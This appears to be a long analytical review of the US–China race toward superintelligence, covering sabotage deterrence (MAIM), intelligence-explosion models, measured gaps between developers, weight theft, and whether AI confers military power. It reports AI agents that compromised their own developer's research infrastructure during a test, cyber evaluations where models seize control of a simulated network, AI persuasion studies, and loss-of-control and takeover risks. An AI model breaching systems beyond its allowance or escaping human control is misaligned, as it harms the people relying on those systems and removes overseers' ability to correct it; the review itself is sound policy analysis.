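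A lead might also become total gradually, as in RAND's model. Katzke and Futerman allow for this but think it unlikely, because the losing side would see the result coming and interfere, and because gradual advances tend to spread between countries. RAND's model casts doubt on that spread, and interference would again risk war.

Governments also won't know in advance whether the leader's advantage will be partial or total. If the leader expects a partial advantage but its rival fears a total one, the rival may attack to prevent an outcome that was never going to happen.

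### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their proposal relied on the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman feared. The paper argued that a superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. If every government expected this, none would make an open bid for sole control. The paper called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

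The sabotage would escalate in steps, and starting small would give the rival a chance to back down. A state would begin with covert interference, such as degrading a rival's training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. MAIM aims to disable a project before it succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff its name recalls, depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. The saboteur therefore needn't survive a first strike, and it doesn't matter whether the victim can tell who was responsible. The saboteur does need to know roughly what its rival is doing, be able to damage the project and be willing to accept the consequences,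 and the rival has to believe all this.

Hendrycks and Khoja think these conditions largely hold already. Frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, most labs have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect governments to attack one another's projects by default, without any agreed rules. MAIM is meant to turn that default into a more stable standoff. Governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable, agree to inspections, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that others suspected them of preparing a bid for dominance.

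### Would the threat of sabotage work?

A threat needs a trigger, and Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* notes that mutual assured destruction (MAD) has a clear one, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks's main example for AI is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs do AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to frontier AI, objects that this trigger comes very late and that a developer can approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. The role of coding agents in AI engineering has grown gradually, which supports this objection.

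Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can still deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. The point about vagueness is fair, but everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas a fully automated research programme might look much like the partly automated one that ran in the same building the month before.

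Detection is therefore harder than definition. MIRI finds the proposal circular because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this by threatening something other than the suspicious project, but that would be much more provocative. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections an automated research programme takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which is enough time for rivals to act. They add that inspections could later support earlier and more precise limits. MIRI would start with those earlier limits, on advanced chip factories or on concentrations of computing power, because outsiders can see such facilities more easily.

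A developer can also make sabotage less effective by spreading its work over many sites, defending them better and keeping backups. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If an attack every six months wiped out two months' work, a 12-month project would still finish in 16 months. MIRI's reviewer had played in tabletop exercises where China and the United States sabotaged each other, and had yet to see even missile strikes stop AI development altogether. The players may have underestimated sabotage, but backups do limit the damage it can do. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better algorithms and chips will eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary, so deterrence could delay progress but probably couldn't stop it permanently.

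Hendrycks and Khoja accept delay as a goal because they want a few years to build a more stable system. They say that a rival determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions. With delay as the goal, part of the proposal still holds. However, a government that expects to gain the whole world, or to lose everything if it stops, will not give up over a four-month delay. To deter it, another government would have to threaten punishment well beyond the AI project, which is riskier than threatening sabotage.

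In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a February 2026 essay for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, Mazarr considers this risk the worst feature of MAIM. He argues that the Cold War didn't become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first official policy. Each country would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough it couldn't reliably recognise. Neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and a country that finished building superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that superintelligence creates these tensions with or without their strategy. They are right that critics sometimes blame MAIM for dangers of the race itself. But a government with a published policy of attacking, and officials whose job is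 to prepare the attack, may act on a false alarm it would otherwise have ignored.

### Being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is bad even for a selfish country. They list five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a build-up of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of decisions to AIs that each do what they are told. Solving alignment would directly prevent only the takeover. Much of the rest would have to be dealt with through legislation, diplomacy and public debate, which would not become ten times faster just because AI did.

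They also question whether racing helps with alignment. Safety researchers do need advanced models to study, as Amodei says. But if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as much time to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. And a test showing that a model is unsafe is of little use if competition makes it impossible to hold the model back.

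Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to show how these points change the decision. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and then lower the value of racing, first because a mutual race is more dangerous than its advocates think, and then because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. After both changes, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 3 and the other country 0. A country then does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if its rival races.

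Their case therefore depends on the rival's reaction. If a country's decision to race raises its rival's chance of racing from q to r, holding back is worth 3 − 3q and racing is worth 3 − 2r. Holding back is better only if r is more than one and a half times q. A country that thinks its rival has a 30 per cent chance of racing if left alone should hold back if its own race would push that above 45 per cent. If the rival's chance of racing when left alone is already above two-thirds, the country should race regardless of how the rival would react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact numbers seriously. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic because a country can change its rival's behaviour through its own behaviour, threats and offers.

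In a 2026 article, Matthew Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of racing under three headings. The first and simplest danger is that the country that starts a race may lose it. A rival that had been content to follow might decide that it has to win, and could catch up partly by stealing models.

The race could also trigger a war that nobody planned. Governments can count missiles, but they can't count AI capability, so each side might believe it would win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that its military computers were already compromised. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a weaker state might let a machine decide whether to launch its nuclear missiles. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Taiwan adds to the tension because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

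Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that a state would deliberately start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that visible signs of an intelligence explosion might make leaders equally reckless.

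Their third danger is that the AI escapes human control. *The Hopium Wars* calls the contest a "suicide race" because everybody loses if either country finishes. Rendall and colleagues are less certain. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, and they argue that even an uncertain threat to human survival deserves serious precautions. A race reduces the time and money for safety research, encourages secrecy and lets the least cautious developer decide for everyone. They also doubt that America would use a lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, because the Trump administration has shown so little interest in alignment.

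### Whether China is racing

If China isn't racing to build superintelligence, an American sprint could prompt it to start. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see less secrecy and looser controls on technology so far than in the nuclear arms race. They also cite the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the claim that China is racing for dominance has been promoted almost entirely by people and companies linked to the United States. Many of them work in the technology industry, which benefits from the claim. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

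Mazarr gives a similar account of Chinese officials, who seem to see the competition as gradual and to care as much about using AI widely as about having the best model. This evidence is mainly public statements and visible spending, so it can't rule out a secret programme, but it is better than the evidence American advocates have offered for the opposite claim. China could also reverse this approach within months, which is why Rendall and colleagues say "yet".

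Beliefs about the race affect how aggressively people are willing to act. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity were inclined to recommend action against Chinese AI progress.

### Resilience instead of sabotage

Several RAND researchers want the United States to make itself hard to attack instead of threatening to attack others. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient, and developing defences against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to panic, and the rival would gain less by attacking.

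In Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its data centres and the rest of society against disruption. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers anyone absolute power. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a competitive reason for similar measures. Over a long contest, a country's gain from AI is what it earns minus what it loses to accidents, misuse and disruption, so managing risk well can be an advantage.

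Mazarr wants data centres to be dispersed and hardened because that would make a first strike pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, fear that it would also remove a rival's means of stopping a bid for dominance without war. Mazarr is probably right if progress is as gradual as he expects, but if one country could leap ahead in a few months, his policy would force the others to choose between submitting and launching a much larger attack. Resilience also does little about an AI that escapes its developer, unless the extra security and Mazarr's broader work on alignment and control can contain it.

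### What a defender of racing can still answer

A defender of racing can begin by using some critics' arguments to answer others. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival will attack to stop an American project, but MIRI and Mazarr argue that such an attack would probably fail. If MIRI and Mazarr are right, a rational rival might not try, and building superintelligence would be safer than *The Manhattan Trap* suggests. This is a good reply to the claim that racing gives rivals a rational reason to go to war, but a weaker one to the worry that a frightened government might act on bad intelligence.

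A defender of racing can also argue that an agreement to hold back would only postpone the problem. Both *Against racing to AGI* and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let more developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run. If somebody will build it eventually, a careful government might do better to finish while the necessary equipment is still rare. Katzke and Futerman would say that a delay is valuable if people use it to learn how to control such systems, and their argument is stronger as long as safety research is progressing.

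Speed might even reduce the danger of war. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, considers whether the greatest risk comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead. In her essay, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating could improve stability. If that period carried a 2 per cent risk of war each year, shortening it from ten years to three would lower the total risk from about 18 per cent to 6. But if hurrying raised the chance of losing control by more than 12 percentage points, it would do more harm than good, assuming the two outcomes were equally bad.

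Finally, a defender of racing can point out that even some critics want the United States to keep up. Mazarr wants continued investment, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, recommends that the country stay competitive. Whether keeping up is enough depends on whether the leader can suddenly pull away.

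## How long a lead lasts when AI speeds up AI research

A leader can pull away from close rivals only if AI speeds up the leader's research more than theirs. That depends on how much each advance helps with the next and how soon rivals get the same help.

### Returns to research effort

Better AI supplies more research labour, but further improvements get harder to find, and whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

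dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is greater than 0 because later ideas are harder to find than early ones.

Now suppose that A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, and that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power C multiplied by A, and putting CA in place of L gives

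dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of efficiency rises when λ is greater than β. Each lasting doubling of research effort yields λ/β doublings of efficiency, and the added efficiency supplies more research effort. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, a doubling of effort yields one and a half doublings of efficiency, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the values are reversed, it yields only two-thirds of a doubling, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

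According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, estimates from past research on algorithms suggest that the real ratio could be below one but has a good chance of being above it. Researchers' computing power was growing quickly at the time, so it is hard to tell how much they would have achieved with a fixed supply.

The equation also describes a growing supply of researchers who never get cleverer. Ord treats this as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence. But he doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kind of system good at tasks where no automatic test can distinguish good answers from bad ones, and diplomacy is surely one of those tasks.

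In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of Forethought classify the feedback loops by what AI improves. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves algorithms and training methods but runs on existing chips. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips, and in a full-stack explosion, it also helps build the factories that make them. The software loop is the fastest and needs the fewest partners, so it suits a single company that is already ahead. The full-stack loop draws on a whole industrial economy and takes much longer, which gives a country with many factories a chance to catch up.

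### How quickly the loop can turn

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, but a better model arrives only after somebody has designed and trained it. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of AI improving AI the generation time. It might be seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around a model, months for one that improves the main training run, and decades for one that replaces today's machines for printing chips. The fast cycles probably run out of improvements soon unless the slow ones produce a better model.

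In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the generation time shrinks towards zero. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord proves that in such loops, capability goes to infinity by a particular date only if the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite one. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so capability stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are.

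Bostrom's and Davidson's steepest curves, on which a small lead becomes enormous, require generation times to approach zero, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that they can. Even if they don't, growth could still be faster than exponential, and leads could still widen a great deal.

A minimum generation time limits how many generations ahead the leader can get. In the earlier example of a six-month lead and three-month training runs, the leader is two generations ahead, which makes it four times as capable if each generation doubles capability. If each generation took a week, the same lead would be 26 generations, and the leader would be about 67 million times as capable.

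Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might have several phases. Growth first accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, then continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally levels off near some limit of the hardware, the algorithms or the training data. In this last phase, the follower catches up. Suppose capability at first doubles every month and can rise at most a thousandfold, and the follower is four months behind. After five months the leader is about 16 times as capable as the follower. After ten months it is 8 times as capable, after fifteen 1.4 times, and after twenty it is about 1 per cent ahead. The leader in this example has roughly a year to use its advantage, unless it can obstruct the follower or its larger supply of chips gives it a higher limit.

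Measurements taken partway through AI's growth cannot show which curve it is following. Monthly growth that rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent would look like the start of a climb towards infinity, but it would also fit much less extreme curves. Ord would like regulators to consider requiring frontier developers to report their generation times.

Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, though he considered one credible, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. By November, some other experts held very different views. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported for the military news site Defense One that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year, and that AI's effect on research might create a runaway loop. The measurements are less dramatic than the shorter of these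 two forecasts.

### How large the effect was in 2026

Most of the data comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added in May. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic considers both the eightfold and fourfold figures higher than the real gain.

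Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, calculated how eight times as much code would affect research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This result barely depends on how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. But if AI uses nearly twice as many lines of code for the same job, the factor falls to about two.

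Research also needs computing power for experiments, which a coding agent does not provide. Kwa borrows a formula in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With computing power held fixed, 2.8 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the speed. Doubling the speed would take 3.5 times the labour, and going ten times as fast would take about 66 times, though nobody has tested the formula that far from current conditions. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, but his result fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace of progress.

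Kwa reports that computing power triples every year, which by itself would multiply research input by about 1.6 a year. So research can get much faster even if AI's direct contribution stays modest. But a developer has to buy the chips, and rivals with money can buy them too.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times the human amount, and Kwa's formula would give about 2.2 times the speed. That estimate is probably too high, because many agents working in parallel get in one another's way. OpenAI also found that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but it had more computing power by then. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less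 than these figures do, and says computing power may become a more important limit.

People still supply much of the judgement. More than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported newer figures from OpenAI in November. Agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

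Anthropic has some evidence that this judgement gap is closing. In one experiment, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23 per cent of the possible improvement in performance. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

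Anthropic also had its models suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A model used as a judge rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, as better than the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these results show that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

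How long a lead lasts depends on how fast the models themselves improve. Amodei writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its successors. METR had unusual access to his company, Anthropic, to check this sort of claim. But METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might speed up other developers. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

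A LessWrong user had an AI redraw METR's published chart of the capabilities of Anthropic's models in several ways (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). The user works with a recent trend of 29 points a year, but finds that the data also fits a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. There are too few models to tell which explanation is right. The 1.63 figure is close to Kwa's factor of 1.8, which is mildly reassuring about both, although only the 1.63 figure includes gains from extra computing power.

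### Measured gaps between developers

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is a lead of roughly four months. Eight days after the record was set, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with Fable 5.2.

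Training a frontier model takes longer than eight days, so OpenAI must have had its new model finished or nearly finished when Anthropic released its own. Most of that four-month lead was therefore a difference in release dates.

Open-weight models, which let anyone download their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), are further behind. Epoch AI found that the best ones trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. At the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be almost seven months. Either the frontier was moving faster than usual in early 2026, or a few large releases distorted the average over such a short period.

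Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. The gap may have narrowed since Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced its open-weight Kimi-K3 in July 2026. Kimi-K3 ranked third on a widely used independent index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In Moonshot's own published results, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks.

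The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. This is consistent with a lead of several months, because a follower can be half a year behind and score only a few points lower on a test that is nearly too easy for the best models. Ord argues more broadly that AI progress has no natural unit. Chess programs, for instance, have improved linearly on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of winning. A lead measured in months is easier to interpret than one measured in percentages, though it still depends on which benchmarks are included.

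### What a few months are worth

A lead of a given number of months represents more progress when progress is faster. At ten times the old pace, a four-month lead equals 40 months of progress at the old pace. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an explosion without changing the shape of the curve. The table converts two leads into months of progress at the old pace, using Kwa's factor of 1.8 and factors of three and ten from Davidson. 80,000 Hours reports that Davidson estimated in March 2025 that one year would most likely contain three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten.

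| Speed of AI research compared with the old pace | Value of a four-month lead | Value of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 1.8 | 7 months | 13 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 21 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 70 months |

The table assumes that the lead still lasts four or seven months after the speed-up. It would be shorter if everyone sped up at once, as Kokotajlo came to see. But if each developer speeds up tenfold only when its own AI becomes good enough, a follower four months behind speeds up four months after the leader. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. Both then move at the same speed, so the lead stays at four months but represents ten times as much progress as before.

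How long a lead lasts therefore depends heavily on whether a follower can buy the AI that speeds up research or has to build it. At the moment, it can buy something quite close. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, and each reports large effects on its own research. A laboratory that can't use either company's products can download an open-weight model that is several months older. This access spreads the speed-up widely and helps explain why the measured gaps haven't grown dramatically. That could change if the leaders kept their best research models to themselves. Anthropic's staff already had Claude Mythos Preview for a time before outsiders did.

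The effect could be even larger outside AI research. If the century of progress that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts took five years, a four-month lead in technology generally would equal almost seven years of progress at the normal pace. But a country would need to build and use the resulting inventions to benefit, and the leads measured at present are in AI models rather than in technology generally.

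### Theft, copying and hidden models

A follower can also close the gap without doing the research, most quickly by stealing the leader's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identified about 38 kinds of attack that could achieve this. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure in a test that went wrong. If those agents could get in, a capable foreign intelligence service probably could too.

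A thief who steals the leader's weights gets its AI but not its computing power. In Ord's version of Jones's equation, if two developers have the same A, the ratio of their rates of progress is the ratio of their computing power raised to the power λ. If the leader has ten times as much computing power and λ is 0.6, it improves about four times as fast as the thief and soon starts to rebuild its lead, though another theft could erase it again.

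Faster research makes a stolen model go out of date sooner. If the leader were working ten times as fast as before, a thief that needed three months to get the model running would fall two and a half years behind, measured at the old pace. But a model that can automate research would also let the thief speed up its own research much earlier, so it is worth stealing even if it is no longer the best.

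Copying a model from its outputs is slower but requires no break-in. In a method called distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, which gives a leader another reason to keep its best model private.

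Employees who leave also take methods with them. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment imply that a few facts about how it uses AI in research could help a competitor. A departing employee would know many such facts. However, The Next Web reports that migration of AI specialists to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent. That leaves fewer people who might later take American methods home, but it also leaves more of the world's talent available to America's rivals from the start.

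Unreleased models make all these gaps hard to see. In METR's chart, dprkay noticed two unnamed Anthropic models that share dates with public ones and differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of recent progress. Outsiders cannot be sure that other hidden differences are as small. Suppose Chinese public models are seven months behind American ones, the best American laboratory has an internal model three months ahead of its public ones, and the best Chinese laboratory has one between one and five months ahead of its own. The true lead would then be between five and nine months. That uncertainty is tolerable at today's speeds, but at ten times the old pace, the four-month range would cover more than three years' worth of progress at the old pace.

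## Whether greater intelligence gives power over armed rivals

An AI can act on a rival country only through weapons, computer networks, people or money, however well it thinks. Turning better thinking into more force always requires a physical step that intelligence alone doesn't provide, and rivals can often anticipate that step.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main example of a technological lead deciding a war is the Gulf War of 1991. According to *Situational Awareness*, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people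 and more than 3,000 tanks.

The comparison is good evidence that a lead can be decisive in battle without being godlike. It is less clear whether AI would give anyone a lead that large. If military technology advanced ten times faster, roughly as Aschenbrenner expects, it would take a lead of two to three years to match the coalition's advantage, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average.

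The coalition's lead also consisted of finished equipment and trained crews. The coalition spent about half a year moving them to the Gulf and then bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. A country whose AI had just designed better weapons would have only the designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. If it had been able to destroy a few cities in coalition countries, the coalition might not have attacked, even with better tanks.

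### From designs to weapons

The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that an AI might work out how to make a drone swarm fight extremely well, but somebody would still have to build the factories, settle the production process and fit the drones into an army. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to the country that best reorganises its arms industry, which depends more on politics than on AI.

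Aschenbrenner answers that robots will do the work. He expects robot factories to multiply quickly, so that the leader could make millions of interceptors and billions of drones. The leader would then not need workers, but it would still need ore, electricity and machine tools, and ordinary factories would have to build the first robots.

Slow production also gives rivals warning. Suppose a new weapon takes three years to build in useful numbers and a rival's spies notice after one year. The rival then has two years to copy it or prepare a defence, even if its own AI is several months behind. If robots cut production to three months, the spies would have to notice within weeks to give useful warning.

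A country whose economy had outgrown the others, as in Davidson's and RAND's models, could afford far more weapons, but it would still need factories to build them and would then have to find a way to use them safely.

A leader could also try to deny its rivals chips or energy. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the same collection, notes that most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. No single country controls all of them. The leader would need their governments to enforce a ban, or soldiers to seize or block the plants, and having a better AI provides neither. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a country can use a data centre in another country. Energy is harder to deny, since a large country can build its own power stations. In either case, the rival keeps the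 chips and missiles it already has.

### Cyberattack

Breaking into computers requires less physical preparation than any other form of attack, and current models are already good at it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The two Astra models took control of their target in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had reported only in April that a model had, for the first time, completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

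Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI gave it strong security and did not deliberately leave a way in. Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login details for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

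The test was easier than a real attack. Protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI was looking for the intruder or trying to remove it. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual security features, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An army would have people watching its most important networks, and if they noticed an intruder, they might cut off its access long before 15 hours had passed.

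Results on real products are also strong but less complete. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers attacks on real software and hardware. The model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

To use these skills in a war, an attacker must first reach the right computers. Some of the most important ones are not connected to outside networks, so someone may have to carry the attack in by hand or tamper with the equipment before it is delivered. The attacker must then use the access to gain a lasting advantage. Shutting down an enemy's radar for a day is much more useful to a country with aircraft ready to take off than to one without them.

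The advantage may not last long either. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that open-weight models trailed the best models in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and by less in early 2026. Defenders can also use AI to find their own weaknesses. Fearon thinks that if both sides had such tools, neither could trust its own systems to work, which might make both more reluctant to attack. He worries more about a country that could clear every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's command systems. That country could have a great advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

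### Persuasion

An AI might also avoid a fight by persuading the people who control the weapons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. In the other experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

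AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides rather than from unusual insight into people. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who rated the policies again 5 to 10 months later.

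Warnings also reduce AI's influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested when people were told it was meant to persuade them and were shown its instructions.

An officer who guards nuclear weapons is harder to persuade than a paid volunteer with an opinion about British policy. The AI would have to reach that officer, keep the conversation going and overcome training meant to prevent this kind of manipulation. Other officers would then have to go along. A government can also keep foreign chatbots away from its commanders much more easily than from voters. These experiments tested existing models, so they can't rule out much stronger persuasion by a superintelligence. Fearon expects AI propaganda mostly to make people more divided and distrustful. That could weaken a rival without making it obey.

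### Finding and destroying nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. Fearon takes this point from the economist Thomas Schelling and argues that superintelligence wouldn't change it. An invader with far better drones and tanks would still risk losing its own cities. To escape that risk, it would have to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, shoot down almost everything the rival launched, or block the launch order.

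Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligent attacker could probably destroy the weapons first. Better sensors and analysis might find even the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions of drones the size of mice could slip across the border, find the rest and sabotage them.

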